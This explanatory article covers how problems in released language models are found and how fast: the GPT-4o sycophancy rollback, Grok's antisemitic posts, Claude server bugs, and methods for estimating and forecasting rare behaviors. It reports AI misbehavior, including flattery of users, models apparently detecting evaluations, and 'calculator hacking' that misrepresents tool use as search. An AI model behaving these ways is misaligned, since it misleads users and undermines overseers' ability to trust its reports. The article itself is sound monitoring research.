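# How behavioral problems in released language models are found, by whom, and how fast

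## What a behavioral problem is and how the delay in finding it is measured

A behavioral problem is something a released language model tends to do that its developer did not intend or its users would object to, such as flattery, deception, or acting without permission. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, generate text partly by chance, so the same question can get a sensible reply now and a bad one a minute later. A single odd reply is therefore little evidence of a behavioral problem, because a problem recurs, though possibly at a very low rate.

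People find some of these problems within hours of release and others after a year. Measuring this delay requires a starting point, which depends on how the model was released.

### How a model reaches people

Most people use language models through a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Businesses and programmers more often use a programming interface, or API, through which their own software sends text to the model and gets text back. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools. In agent products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the model edits files and runs programs on the user's behalf. Each product has a harness, the software that gives the model its standing instructions, its tools and its memory of earlier chats.

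These routes rarely open on the same day. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-4.1 went to API customers in April 2025 and to paying ChatGPT users on May 14. GPT-5-Codex was released in Codex on September 15 of that year and in the API eight days later. Companies also release in stages within one product. GPT-5 reached ChatGPT's free, individual and team plans gradually, and enterprise and university customers got it later. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, GPT-6.1 Terra was still arriving product by product in October 2026, in ChatGPT Work and Codex. So a model has several release dates, and a problem that occurs only in agentic work cannot appear until an agent product has the model.

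Developers test models before releasing them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists question sets, safety checks, hands-on sessions with expert staff and small trials with real users. Such testing misses some problems because it covers too few replies. Xun, Johnson and colleagues note in *PosteriorBench* (2026) that a released model answers more requests, and more varied ones, than testers ever send it. To collect examples of behaviors as rare as one reply in 100,000, they drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from one small model. A developer who sampled 10,000 replies before release would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no case of a behavior that rare. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. If each received a single reply a week, the behavior would occur about 5,000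 times a week.

Tests are also artificial. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, points out that controlled tests leave out the shifting conditions of real use. It also notes that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in tests. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), developers typically meet the full range of failures only after release. Forecasting has improved: in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), predicted rates of misbehavior for GPT-5.4 mostly fell within a factor of two to five of the real ones. However, the forecasts covered only 20 kinds of misbehavior, all of them already identified.

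### Three causes that look alike

A user sees only a bad reply, not its cause, which may be the model's disposition (what training has made it inclined to do) or a fault in the harness or in the servers that run the model.

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, described in full below, was a disposition. OpenAI had changed the model's training, which made it more inclined to please users.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had a clear harness fault that July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that at about 11 PM on July 7, xAI changed code upstream of the bot, which reactivated old instructions. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The next day, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI blamed the code, which it called "independent of the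 underlying language model", in a statement that Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* reproduced. That probably understates the model's role, since another model might have ignored the same instructions.

Anthropic supplied the server example a few weeks later. Users complained that Claude had got worse, just as they would have if Anthropic had retrained it badly. The company traced the complaints to three bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one sent some requests to the wrong servers, one put odd characters or broken code in some replies, and one made the system sometimes pick worse wording than it should have. In its worst hour, the routing bug affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Each bug caused different symptoms and occurred at different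 rates on each type of hardware, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When users complained about Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic again blamed specific technical causes (Fortune, 2026).

An investigator can often tell the causes apart by sending the same request through different routes. A fault that appears in the chat product but not in the bare API suggests a problem in the harness. If it varies with the time of day or the hardware, the servers are the more likely cause, and if it persists through every change of route, the cause is probably the model itself. This check can mislead, however. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that the April update was available only in ChatGPT. Anyone who had compared ChatGPT with the API that weekend would have found the API version less flattering and might have wrongly blamed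 the harness. Whoever keeps the list of problems should therefore include all three kinds and fill in the cause later.

### The six channels

A channel is a route by which a problem becomes known. Ordinary users cover the widest range of situations, but each sees only their own chats. Business customers run the same kind of task thousands of times and keep logs, so they can notice a small change, though only in their own line of work. Through a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders to report flaws and learns which problems skilled people can provoke on purpose. Independent auditors, such as academic groups and government institutes, can test one behavior methodically across many models, but they usually lack access to real conversations. Journalists hear from people whom a model has harmed and can get insiders to talk. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025),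 a *New York Times* investigation by Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

The sixth channel is the developer's own analysis of production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles. Only the developer can look across all of it, and problems can be found this way very quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. But such monitoring detects what people have set it to look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

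### Seven dates and one delay

For any problem, whichever channel brings it in, seven dates are worth writing down:

- Start of exposure: when people could first meet the problem in a product they use.
- First encounter: when it first happened to someone. Usually only the developer's logs could supply this date, and often nobody looks.
- First recognition: when someone first saw it as a problem and left a record, such as a forum post, a support ticket or an internal memo.
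- First report: when word of it reached someone able to act. A forum post that no employee reads is a recognition without a report.
- Developer's confirmation: when the developer accepted that the problem was real.
- Public disclosure: when the developer or anyone else described it openly.
- Fix: when the behavior stopped, or fell to a level the developer accepts.

Discovery latency is the time from the start of exposure to the first recognition of the problem. It excludes everything that happens afterwards, because a company can notice a problem quickly and act on it slowly, or the reverse, and a single figure from release to repair would not show which happened. Latency can also be measured in exposure, the amount of use in which the problem could have appeared. If hundreds of millions of people have the model from the day of release, a problem found within days can still have a long latency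 by this measure.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, already asks for some of these dates. Developers report when a serious incident began and ended, or the "best approximations", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They have between two and 15 days to report, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Signatories must also watch news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report. The deadline limits how long a company can wait to report an incident it knows about, but it doesn't shorten the time before anybody notices one.

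### The flattery update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI was revising it every month or two. The April revision flattered users excessively, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that the revision also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The problem came from the later stage of training, in which the model writes replies, each reply gets several scores, and high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. For this revision, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

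Before launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users. They liked it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. A trial like that could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured approval, and training had just optimized the model for approval.

The staff who tried the model by hand came closer to catching the problem. OpenAI conceded that some expert testers had felt the behavior was "slightly off", but said that nobody had explicitly flagged flattery and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate the user, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, although Anthropic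 had built one in 2022. OpenAI weighed good trial results against the testers' impressions and launched the model. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the testers should have had a veto, because a company that cannot explain why its own experts are uneasy does not yet know what it is releasing. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such judgments even when the trial results look good.

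The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away, and that Friday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X, "yeah it glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for flattery). PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) reproduced the post. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Press accounts are less precise about these dates, and PC Gamer describes the whole episode as over in 48 hours. OpenAI then published a short explanation, followed by a longer one on May 2.

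By this account, exposure began on April 24 and the first recognition came no later than April 25, so the latency is about a day. Nobody has published the date of the first encounter, but it almost certainly happened by Friday, April 25. Either Altman's reply or the company's conclusion on Sunday could count as confirmation. This account assumes that the problem began with the April update, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

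### When the start date is uncertain

Altman blamed more than the April update. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. The update before April's came out on March 27. Al-Sibai reported in *Tone Shift*, an article for the news site Futurism, that Altman's admission followed weeks of user complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received a rush of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Unless all of those emails came between March 27 and the end of the month, the behavior is older than the March 27 update too.

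The latency changes with each choice:

| Start of exposure | First recognition | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| April 24, rollout of the April update | April 25, Altman's reply | 1 day |
| April 24 | April 27, OpenAI's own conclusion | 3 days |
| March 27, the previous update | April 25 | 29 days |
| April 24 | Before launch, the testers' discussion on Slack | Less than zero |

If the Slack discussion counts as recognition, as in the last row, then discovery took no time and the whole delay came from the decision to launch. A search team that classified the episode as slow detection would buy better monitoring, even though monitoring was not what failed.

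The end date also depends on how the problem is defined. OpenAI went back to the March version, which Altman's remark had also covered, and kept it as the default until August, when GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced it. The fix took days if the problem is the extra flattery added in April, but months if it is GPT-4o's flattery as a whole.

Other cases have the same ambiguity. xAI dated the Grok fault to the night of July 7, while Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to instructions xAI had published over the July 4 weekend, which told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In *Model output quality* (2025), on its public status page, Anthropic dated its routing bug from August 5, with the impact growing from August 29. The company opened an incident in the first week of September, so the delay is about four weeks if counted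 from the bug's start, or about one if counted from when the bug affected enough replies that people could be expected to encounter it.

Developers make this harder when they change models quietly. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release note gave few details. In October 2026, OpenAI was still telling customers in its API changelog that the snapshot underlying one of its models "will be regularly updated". A user who notices a change in such a model can record when they noticed it but has no way to tell when it was made. An accurate record then gives a range of dates and the reason for it.

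### The problems that nobody has found

A second distortion would remain even if every date were exact, because latency can be measured only for problems that someone has found. Suppose a model comes out on January 1 with ten problems. Four take five days to find, three take 60 days and three take 600. A list made on December 31 would include only the first seven, with an average latency of 29 days and a median of five. For all ten, the average is 200 days and the median is 60.

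If a problem's exposure began on day *s* and the list closes on day *T*, the problem is listed only if its latency is at most *T* − *s*. Statisticians call this right truncation. It always biases the published delays downward, most strongly for recent models, where *T* − *s* is small. A table of discovery times may therefore seem to show problems being found faster each year only because the problems that take longer to find have not yet been found in the newer models.

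Searching old records recovers some of what is missing. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the researchers' monitoring method would have detected the growth by October 2024. Wide public discussion of GPT-4o's behavior came only in April 2025, some 11 months after the rise began, when the flattery update made the behavior obvious. Reddit's users are not typical of ChatGPT's, and their posts are only a rough guide to what the model does, because people post about what they find worth writing about. The researchers also knew in hindsight which trend would matter. Still, the one-day latency of the April update covers only the most conspicuous part of a much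 longer development.

The latency of some problems is never measured because the version that had them is replaced before anyone notices them. OpenAI's release notes list GPT-4o updates on January 29 and March 27, 2025, so the January version was current for 57 days. In that time, users could not have found a problem that takes three months of daily use to notice. If the problem carried over into the March version, whoever found it would probably date it from March instead of January.

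## Estimating how long a problem will stay unnoticed

A rough estimate of the delay takes four numbers: how many conversations a product handles in a day, the share of them in which the behavior occurs, the chance that a user who meets it recognizes it as a problem, and the chance that this user's report reaches someone who can act on it. Multiplied together, they give the number of useful reports per day, *m*:

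*m* = conversations per day × share with the behavior × chance of recognition × chance that a report gets through

If every conversation has the same small chance of leading to a useful report, and conversations do not affect one another, the chance that no report has come by day *T* is e^(−*mT*), where *m* is the expected number of useful reports per day and e is about 2.718. For example, if a million conversations in a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a report, the chance that none does is 0.999999 to the power of a million, which is about 37 percent, or e^(−1). Software engineers use the same formula for the chance that a program will run for a given time without failing, with the program's failure rate in place of *m*. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) reproduces Musa's 1987 version of it.

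If useful reports arrive at an average rate of *m* a day, the expected wait for the first is 1/*m* days, though the actual wait varies widely. When *m* is 0.01, the average wait is 100 days, but one time in 20 the first report comes within about five days, and one time in 20 it takes more than 300. If nobody acts until *k* reports have come in, the expected wait is *k*/*m* days.

Discovery latency ends earlier, when someone first recognizes the problem and records it anywhere, so estimating it doesn't require the fourth number. Suppose users encounter a behavior 10 times a day, and in one encounter in 20 the user recognizes the problem and posts about it. The first post will appear after about two days. If only one post in 50 reaches the developer, the first useful report will take about 100 days.

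### Three cases

| | Common habit, large product | Rare behavior, large product | Rare behavior, small product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100 million | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Share with the behavior | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Encounters a day | 10 million | 10 | 0.01 |
| Useful reports per encounter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Useful reports a day | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
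| Expected wait for the first | 14 minutes | 100 days | 100,000 days |

Few users report a mild habit, but with 10 million encounters a day, someone soon does. The rare behavior is presumably more striking, so the table assumes users are 100 times as likely to report it when they see it, yet it still takes more than three months to surface. In the small product the wait is about 274 years, so its users will effectively never report the problem.

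Both rare cases need an average of 10 billion conversations before the first useful report. The large product reaches that number in 100 days. A small company that builds on someone else's model therefore depends on other companies' users to find the model's rare problems, but those users won't find a problem that only the small company's own product triggers.

Developers also replace models. If a version is current for *L* days, the chance that someone usefully reports the problem in that time is 1 − e^(−*mL*). One GPT-4o update was current for 57 days. Over that period, the chance for the rare behavior in the large product is about 43 percent.

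The four numbers multiply, so a tenfold error in any one of them makes the estimated wait wrong by a factor of ten. The share with the behavior is often the easiest to measure, at least for behaviors that a developer already tracks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reported a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, although the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The worst errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the real rate was 35.2, so the forecast would have made the estimated wait 21 times too long. Where nobody has made a forecast, the previous model's rate is a decent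 substitute, since OpenAI's method beat it in only 11 of 20 categories in the same test. But it is no use for a behavior that the previous model didn't have.

When the rate is uncertain, it is safer to average the waits than the rates. Suppose the rate *m* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001 per day. The average rate is about 0.05, which suggests a wait of about 20 days. The two possible waits are 10 and 1,000 days, which average 505 days.

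### Frequent problems surface first

The problems in a new model that produce the most reports tend to surface first, and the rest take longer to find. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows a similar pattern in failures from the testing of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time and was expected to run for another 289 before failing again. After the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units and was expected to run for another 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had lengthened the expected interval less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running time. With 5,000 copies running, someone would encounter a given fault of this kind about once a year, so a large user base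 makes rare problems much faster to find.

*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) gives a limit on how fast people can discover the remaining problems. A problem with rate *r* is still undiscovered after *t* days with probability e^(−*rt*), so on average it adds *r* × e^(−*rt*) to the rate of new discoveries. This contribution is largest when *r* is 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e × *t*), because someone has probably already found a more frequent problem and a rarer one seldom appears. With *N* problems at the start, the rate of new discoveries after *t* days is therefore at most *N*/(e × *t*). If a model had ten problems at release, then after 100 days people will find new ones at a rate of at most 0.037 a day, and the next will take at least 27 days on average.

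The result holds only if usage stays the same, engineers fix each fault as soon as it appears, and fixing one fault doesn't affect the others. The last condition is doubtful for language models, because retraining a model to remove one behavior can change others. *N* is also unknown, so the limit is more useful for showing how slowly the remaining rare faults are found than for predicting when one will be found.

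Bishop and Bloomfield also present evidence that the rates of faults in programs such as operating systems follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the natural logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. For the seven IBM and Stratus products they list, the standard deviation of that curve was mostly around 3, so about two thirds of the faults had rates between a twentieth of the median and 20 times the median. The usual explanation is that multiplying many independent quantities tends to produce a log-normal distribution. The number of useful reports per day is also a product of several quantities, so some problems in a language model could plausibly take hundreds of times as long to surface as others.

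### What the simple formula leaves out

An average reporting rate can hide differences between users. Suppose 1 percent of users, mostly programmers, report one bad reply in ten, and nobody else reports any. The average is 1 in 1,000, as in the table's rare cases. But if the behavior occurs only in late-night conversations about loneliness, which the programmers never have with the model, the expected number of reports is zero. The estimate should use the reporting rate of the people who encounter the behavior, and these are often the people a developer knows least about. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of ordinary software varies considerably from one user to another. In 1993 they knew of no way to use an estimate from one environment to predict reliability in another.

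Encounters also cluster, and if each affected person sees the behavior 20 times but decides only once whether to report it, those 20 encounters count as one. In the rare case at the large product, the wait would rise from 100 days to 2,000. But someone who sees the same odd reply 20 times may also notice a pattern that they would have missed in a single reply.

Clustering in time can change the waits between failures while barely changing the average failure rate. Bishop (1993) found this in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, which tested two programs written to shut down a nuclear reactor. When he fed them unrelated random inputs, the waits fitted a constant failure rate. When he made each input a small random step away from the previous one, as real sensor readings tend to be, the waits followed a power law, with many short ones and a few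 extremely long ones. The longer a program had gone without failing, the less likely it was to fail on the next step. The inputs that caused a given failure lay close together, so the program's current input was still near them just after a failure and had usually drifted away after a long run without one.

One person's conversations are probably more like the second experiment, because people return to the same subjects. Somebody who has used a model for months without trouble may never have encountered the trigger. Across millions of users the effect should mostly average out, but in a small product or for a single tester, the problem can take far longer than 1/*m* to appear.

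A mild habit is a different problem, because the first report is rarely enough for the company to notice it. In the table's first case, 100 people a day report the habit, but suppose the company gets 20,000 complaints a day about everything. Even if complaints arrive at random, the daily total varies by about 141 (the square root of 20,000), so 100 more will not stand out on any one day. After *D* days, the extra complaints total 100*D*, while the random variation grows only to 141 × √*D*. The excess reaches five times the random variation after about 50 days. If staff sort the complaints by subject, and the relevant category normally gets 2,000 a day, this takes five days. With 10 reports of the habit a day instead of 100, both waits are 100 times as long.

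Those figures are optimistic because real complaints also rise and fall with the news, outages and the day of the week. The figures are based on staff knowing the normal level of complaints, and a problem present since the product's launch produces no rise above that level.

Finally, some behaviors can appear only after a person has used the product for *d* days. The expected wait is then *d* + 1/*m*, where *m* is calculated only from people who have used it that long.

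### Rare triggers and rare replies

A behavior that occurs in 1 conversation in 10 million may have a rare trigger that sets it off every time, or it may be set off once in a million times by an everyday request found in 1 conversation in 10. The formula gives the same wait for both, but they need different responses. If the trigger is rare, the user who meets the problem can repeat the request and show it to the developer. If the request is common but the bad reply is rare, a developer who tries the same request will almost certainly see nothing wrong and may close the report, which lowers the fourth number in the formula.

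Real behaviors fall somewhere in between. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models that their makers had trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests. Innocent rewordings of a request could also change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The share in the formula is therefore an average over many wordings, some perhaps thousands of times as risky as others.

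Finding a rare reply by repeatedly querying a model takes thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each reply to correct for the alteration. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model, but it requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester working through a chat window has to keep asking.

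### What adversarial search changes

Adversarial search is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. If a tester's prompts set a behavior off 1 time in 100, 300 prompts give about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, since the chance of missing it every time is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. In general, the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance is about three divided by the rate. If the same behavior occurs in 1 ordinary conversation in 10 million, it takes about 30 million conversations to have the same chance of it appearing even once, and most people who see it won't report it. The tester knows what to look for and can finish in an afternoon, so a skilled outsider sometimes finds a problem that millions of users would have taken months to report.

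The tester's rate of 1 in 100 was measured on the tester's own prompts, so it is a poor guide to how often users will meet the behavior. Estimating that also requires knowing how often users write prompts like those. If such prompts make up 1 in 1,000 conversations, a product with 100 million conversations a day will produce 1,000 cases daily. If they make up 1 in a trillion, the same product will produce one case about every 2,700 years.

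Before a release, OpenAI tests its models on "challenging prompts", real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared these tests with what happened after release. For kinds of misbehavior whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying a representative sample of old conversations was right 92 percent of the time on the same categories. Although the challenging prompts all came from real users, choosing them for their bad results made them poor predictors.

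Some researchers have tried to search efficiently for a behavior while still estimating its probability. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define a random distribution of prompts and search it in stages. At each stage they keep the prompts with the most severe results, record what fraction they kept, and generate similar prompts. If they keep one prompt in ten at each of three stages, the probability of the final result is 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 attempts were enough to estimate the chance of severely overlong answers. But the probability depends on the mathematical construction used to generate the prompts, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as estimates of how common a behavior is in deployment. The figures are useful for comparing two models, but they cannot serve as the share in the formula.

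### Forecasting rare behaviors from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that optimizing to elicit a behavior can find cases too rare to matter and still miss others by searching in the wrong place. They instead use an ordinary test with no failures to predict what would happen over a much larger number of queries.

One forecasting method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the behavior. Even a query that the model refuses nearly every time may have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so the method fits a trend to the highest ones in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

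As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so making the query ten times rarer moves the logarithm a third closer to zero. If this continues, 1 query in 10,000 will have a logarithm of about −6.1, or a probability of 0.2 percent, and 1 in 100,000 will have a probability of 1.7 percent. Jones and colleagues take the logarithm a second time, which turns this pattern into a straight line, and fit the line to the ten highest scores. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three known distributions, and they assume the one called Gumbel.

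They use the line to forecast how bad the worst query will be, how many queries will exceed a given elicitation probability, and the chance that at least one reply in a deployment will show the behavior. The last forecast is the most relevant to delay, because the number of queries at which that chance reaches 50 percent is the median exposure before the first encounter. The chances that someone will recognize the behavior and report it have to be estimated separately.

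Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on several of the company's Claude models. One set of queries tried to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another varied the model's standing instructions and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for instance, to seek power. The tests used between 100 and 1,000 queries. Forecasts of the worst query covered up to 90,000 queries, and forecasts of the chance of any bad reply covered up to 500,000, about three orders of magnitude more than the tests used.

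The Gumbel method's forecasts of the worst query's probability in the first set were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so its misses tended to be large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method. The Gumbel forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given probability were better, typically off by a factor of about six. This is accurate enough to tell a wait of days from a wait of years, but not to schedule a search.

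The method relies mainly on the line staying straight well beyond the test and on the test queries coming from the same mixture as real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports cases where the method fails. The study used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and forecast the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models tested, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

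They trace such errors to the shape of the model's risk scores. The highest scores may curve upward instead of following a line, or deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none and a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. A line fitted to the test's scores cannot reveal a kind of prompt that the test did not include. Jones and colleagues probably did better partly because they generated all the queries for each substance from a single set of instructions, while WildChat's users wrote about whatever they liked. The problems that stay hidden longest are likely to be those whose triggers the test set lacks.

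Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its scores follow the line. In their main experiments this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60, but they tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a more precise way to calculate individual probabilities, which could serve as inputs to the Jones method. Angell and colleagues used their estimates, which take less compute, to predict average and worst-case harm on queries they had not tested.

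Jones and colleagues suggest running the method on live traffic as well. The highest elicitation probability seen so far would indicate how close the model is to a failure, and extending the line would give an estimate of how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk. Using real queries removes most of the mismatch between test and deployment, and the forecast can change as people find new uses for the model. The method would still give no warning of a trigger that nobody has yet come near.

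## Searching the developer's own records of use

A developer that searches its own records can find a problem without waiting for a user to recognize and report it. Its success depends on how many conversations it examines and how reliably it can identify bad replies. No staff could read millions of chats a day, and many users would object if they tried, so developers use language models to read them. In aggregate usage analysis, these models summarize and group a released model's past conversations. In deployment replay, a new model answers old conversations before its release.

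### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the best-documented system for aggregate analysis, which Anthropic built and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Clio starts with a sample of conversations and a list of questions about each one, such as its topic, language or length. It counts some answers directly, and a small language model, told to leave out private details, supplies the rest. If a woman asks for help with a speech for her sister's wedding and mentions the family's names, the model might write only that the user wants help with a wedding speech. Another program converts each of these sentences into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then uses the numbers to group the sentences, and the wedding speech would probably end up with toasts and eulogies.

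Clio next discards every group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of the short descriptions, compares them with some from other groups, and writes a title and a summary. Another model then checks the summaries for private details and removes any group that fails. Thousands of groups can remain, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing assistance down to particular tasks. When Clio is used for research, analysts see titles, summaries and counts, but no conversations.

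Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats that they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a daily run of that size would cost about $18,000 a year.

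Clio also found patterns of use that nobody had asked about. In one large group of conversations, many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce spam, and removed them. Another group led Anthropic to accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Unusual traffic from several accounts turned out to come from people reselling access to Claude.

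Tamkin and colleagues also compared Clio's groups with the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. These findings were useful, but they concerned users and the filters around the model rather than behavioral problems in Claude itself, probably because Clio had grouped the conversations by what users wanted.

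### Asking about the model's behavior

Grouping conversations by topic reveals a behavior only if the behavior occurs mostly within one topic or changes what people ask for. If an update makes a model flatter users in one reply in ten, whatever the subject, the flattering replies will be scattered among wedding speeches, tax questions and computer code. Each group will keep its size and title, so an analyst who compares the groups from before and after the update will see no change.

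Clio can also group conversations by how the model behaved, if the analyst asks about it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example "Does the assistant push back on the user?" An analyst who asks this already suspects that the model gives in too easily. If the question is more open, such as what was wrong with the reply, Claude will find some fault, however trivial, in every conversation, so the results overstate how often things go wrong. The instructions for naming groups make this worse because they favor titles that clearly describe harm. A group of replies that merely agree with the user can be labeled "uncritical sycophancy".

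Anthropic advises analysts to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to use a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations before grouping them. It also points out that the original accuracy tests covered only questions about topics. The 94 percent figure therefore does not apply to questions about the model's behavior or the user's feelings.

A badly worded question is hard to catch because analysts cannot read the conversations behind the answers. In a pilot Anthropic (2026) ran that spring, groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each studied about 250,000 conversations through the tool. They first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of real chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative writing. Anthropic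 withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the question was badly worded.

Despite these difficulties, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the tool in *Who's in Charge?* to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for the risk that users would come away with false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that were not their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In some conversations, Claude endorsed stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

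Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a search for poorly rated conversations would tend to miss them. OpenAI's user ratings likewise favored the flattering GPT-4o update. The study also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in conversations people sent to Anthropic as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people were sending feedback. Because they saw only single conversations, they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

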